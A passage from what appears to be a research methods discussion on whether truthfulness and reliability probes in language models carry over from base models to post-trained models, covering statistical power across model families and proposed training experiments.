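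Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, used the Amber checkpoints to test whether a direction from pretraining still has an effect after fine-tuning. They computed a truthfulness direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to AmberChat's hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.373 to 0.684. AmberChat's own direction raised it to 0.662, so the older direction worked at least as well despite the training in between.

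This result is encouraging for transfer, but it comes from one model, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. A direction that makes answers more truthful also may not detect the model's errors. The direct test would be to apply the halfway checkpoint's probe to AmberChat's own answers and compare it with a refitted probe.

Only the developers of closed frontier models can run these tests on them, because outsiders have access to neither the weights nor the checkpoints from the training stages. The largest model in the table is the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, and Carmichael's largest had 32 billion parameters. Whether the results would hold for the most capable models is unknown.

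### What each possibility predicts

A useful test must give different results depending on which answer to the question is correct. The table shows the result expected under each answer when a post-trained model is compared with its base model, for one target and with the errors held fixed.

| What happens to the signal | Refitted probe | Base model's probe | Controlled score | Answers and confidence |
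|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Same | As good as refitted | Same | Follow the signal as before |
| Strengthened | Better | Better; as good as refitted if the direction stays the same | Higher, unless the output improves too | May not improve |
| Rotated | Same | Worse than refitted | Same | May follow the signal as before |
| Readout only | Same | As good as refitted | Falls if confidence improves, rises if it gets worse | Follow the signal more or less closely |

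These outcomes can occur together. If a signal becomes stronger and also rotates, the refitted probe will improve, while the old probe may improve, stay the same or get worse.

The controlled score is the easiest column to misread because it also depends on the model's confidence. The gain of 0.097 in the smallest Qwen model could come from a change in the internal signal or in the confidence. Scoring the probe and the confidence separately in both versions of the model would help distinguish the two.

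Researchers should choose the layer, token and number of labels for each probe without looking at the post-trained results. If they search many layers in the post-trained model but use one preset layer in the base model, a signal that post-training didn't change could look stronger in the post-trained model. The controls for confidence and wording also have to be the same in every cell.

### Families are the unit, not probes

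Refitting a probe from another random starting point shows how stable the fit is. It doesn't show what would happen in another model, because every probe is fitted to the same saved hidden states from one model.

Treating each probe as a separate observation, instead of averaging the probes for each model, can make the p-value far smaller. When Carmichael tested for differences between families with the seven probes per model as separate observations, the p-value was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Another analysis used one average score per model and adjusted for model size. It shuffled the scores among the families 50,000 times and counted how often the families differed at least as much as they really do, which gave p = 0.053. Carmichael warns that the smaller p-value is too optimistic and doesn't base the main argument on it.

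Even the p-value of 0.053 depends on which model families are in the sample. Leaving out GPT-2 raises it to 0.125, and leaving out Llama lowers it to 0.002, probably because the three Llama models differ so much from each other. Carmichael says that the result stays significant whichever family is removed, but 0.125 isn't significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also says that four families contribute only one model each, although its tables show this only for Mistral and Phi-3. A single model can't be used to estimate how much models within its family vary.

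In the study of authorship judgments, Laubrock handles this better by averaging the results within each model family before testing them. This gives a p-value of 0.012 for the decline after post-training. A more complicated statistical model that used all 18 comparisons gave 0.003, which Laubrock considers too optimistic with only six families.

But these six families are six base models from only four developers, since two are Gemma 3 models and two are OLMo models. If we average each of those pairs first, the same t-test on the published changes gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

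### Separating the base model from the recipe

With several recipes on several base models, a researcher can split the change in a probe's score into parts:

change = overall average + effect of base + effect of recipe + interaction + variation between runs.

The interaction is what remains when a recipe affects some base models differently from others. Suppose base model A starts with a controlled score of 0.25 and base model B with 0.10, and two recipes produce these scores:

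| | After recipe 1 | After recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.25 before) | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B (0.10 before) | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Recipe 1 adds 0.02 to both models' scores and recipe 2 subtracts 0.03 from both, so the recipe matters but there is no interaction. The models' 0.15 gap from before post-training remains. If B instead scored 0.20 after recipe 2, that recipe would weaken the signal in A and double it in B. The interaction would be (0.27 − 0.22) − (0.12 − 0.20) = 0.13, and an average effect for recipe 2 would describe neither model well.

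With only one run per cell, an interaction looks the same as chance variation between runs. Each cell therefore needs at least two runs, and more if the runs differ a lot. The statistical model should also treat the base models as a sample from a larger population. The margin of error will then depend on the number of base models, and fitting more probes to the same models won't shrink it artificially.

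### How many families are enough?

With a small sample, even a perfect result provides limited evidence. Two of the eight model sizes in the Pythia suite have a weak signal, so reshuffling the labels can't give a p-value below 1/28 = 0.036, however large the gap between the two groups. Carmichael gets 1/84 = 0.012 by including the deduplicated 1.4B run, but this counts the same architecture twice.

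A sign test uses only the direction of the score change in each family. If post-training had no consistent effect, the probability of all six families changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. With five families, that probability would be 0.063, so the test couldn't reach significance at the 0.05 level.

| Families | p if all agree | p if one disagrees | 90% margin, SD 0.017 | 90% margin, SD 0.034 |
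|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 | ±0.020 | ±0.040 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 | ±0.014 | ±0.028 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 | ±0.011 | ±0.021 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | ±0.009 | ±0.018 |

With six families, a single exception raises the p-value to 0.219, and exceptions are likely. If post-training strengthened the signal in 80% of all families, a random sample of six would all show an increase only about 26% of the time. The test needs at least nine families to stay significant with one exception.

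A t-test can have more power than a sign test because it uses the size of each change, but it assumes more about how the changes are distributed. In Laubrock's study, the average change was negative in all six families with the original prompt. When averaged over three prompt wordings, it was negative in five of the six. For the averaged results, the t-test gives p = 0.035, while a sign test would give p = 0.219.

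The last two columns of the table are for showing that the signal did not change. They give the margin of error for the average change, depending on the standard deviation (SD) of the change across families. Carmichael used an equivalence margin of ±0.03, twice the largest difference among a model's three best layers, to compare linear and nonlinear probes. That margin would be a reasonable starting point here too.

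The base and instruction-tuned models in the pilot don't pass an equivalence test with this margin. The average change is 0.030 for Qwen, 0.026 for Mistral and −0.001 for Llama. Across the three families, the average is 0.018, with a 90% interval from −0.010 to 0.046. The interval extends beyond the 0.03 margin, so the data don't show equivalence. They don't show a change either, because the interval includes zero.

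The first margin column uses the standard deviation of these three averages, 0.017. An estimate from only three families could easily be half the true value, so it seems wise to plan for 0.034. Six families would then give a margin of ±0.028, which is enough only if the average change turns out to be almost exactly zero. With 12 families, the test could still pass with an average change as large as 0.012.

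Testing individual stages is harder because only three families in the inventory, OLMo, Apertus and Tülu 3, have separate checkpoints for SFT and reinforcement learning, and OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share much of their recipe. Even if all three families agreed, the p-value would be 0.25. To support a general claim about SFT or RLVR, researchers would therefore probably need to run those stages themselves on more base models.

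### Predicting families that nobody has tested yet

Researchers make many choices while developing a probe, and some will suit the particular models they are using. To guard against this, they can make every choice using a few model families and then test their predictions on families they haven't looked at. OLMo and Apertus are good for development because many of their checkpoints are available. Families with only a base and a final model available can serve as the test.

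Results on data that guided a model's development will often look better than results on new data. *Apertus 1.5* used one set of benchmarks to guide development and never used a second set to choose checkpoints. During post-training, the 8B model's average rose by 7.7 percentage points on the first set and 3.5 on the second. The 70B model's average rose by 9.0 and 3.2 points. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

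Wu and Wei tested their scaling law in a similar way. They fitted it to the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next size before measuring that model. With up to a million labels, the predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. This tests predictions only for new sizes within a known family, and the formula's constants differ between families. All their models were base models. Predicting how post-training will change the signal in a new family is a harder test.

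### Experiments that need new training runs

Existing checkpoints can't separate the effects of depth and head count in the Pythia suite. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have hidden states of the same size, so they are a good starting point for new runs. Training the two missing combinations of layers and heads would separate the two effects:

| | 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Pythia-1B (0.246) | New |
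| 24 layers | New | Pythia-1.4B (0.106) |

If 16 heads cause the problem, both models in the right-hand column should score low. If depth causes it, both models in the bottom row should score low. If the problem occurs only when the two are combined, only the existing 1.4B model should score low. The learning rate and batch size have to be the same in all four cells, which may mean retraining the two existing models.

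Three runs per cell would make 12 in total. To test the effect of head count, a researcher would shuffle the head counts among the six runs at each depth. There are 20 ways to do this at each depth and 400 overall, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/400 = 0.005. With two runs per cell, the smallest possible value would be 2/36 = 0.056.

Changing the number of heads is simple, because 16 heads can divide the same hidden state into smaller pieces without adding weights. Changing depth is harder, because more layers make the model larger unless the researcher also makes the layers narrower. The depth comparison is therefore worth running twice, once with constant width and once with constant total size. An effect that appears both times is unlikely to come from width or size.

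Narrowing the layers probably won't much affect how well the models predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) includes models with 20 million parameters, four heads and between 1 and 64 layers. From 16 to 48 layers, the test loss stays between 1.075 and 1.080. If the reliability signal changed a lot over such a range, differences in prediction probably wouldn't explain it. Models this small might be suitable for a first test, since they take much less compute to train and Pythia-70M had a readable signal.

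A separate experiment would apply the same post-training to early and late pretraining checkpoints. Pythia-1.4B scored 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end of pretraining, a gap of 0.108. If the same SFT raised these scores to 0.230 and 0.125, the gap would be 0.105, so almost all of the difference from pretraining would remain. If the scores instead became 0.220 and 0.210, SFT would have restored the signal in the later checkpoint, and the base model's score would have been a poor predictor of the finished model's score.

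Scores can swing between neighboring checkpoints, so the experiment needs several from each period of pretraining. It also needs a control in which the same checkpoints continue ordinary pretraining for as many tokens as SFT uses. Without this control, a recovery that would have happened anyway might look like an effect of SFT.

OLMo 2 would be a better choice than Pythia for studying the correctness of a model's own answers, because its base models are stronger and many of its pretraining checkpoints are available. Later checkpoints will answer more questions correctly, so the comparison should include a set of questions on which all the resulting models give the same answers. Applying the probe from each pretraining checkpoint to the post-trained version of that checkpoint would then show whether a direction that has existed for longer is more likely to survive post-training.
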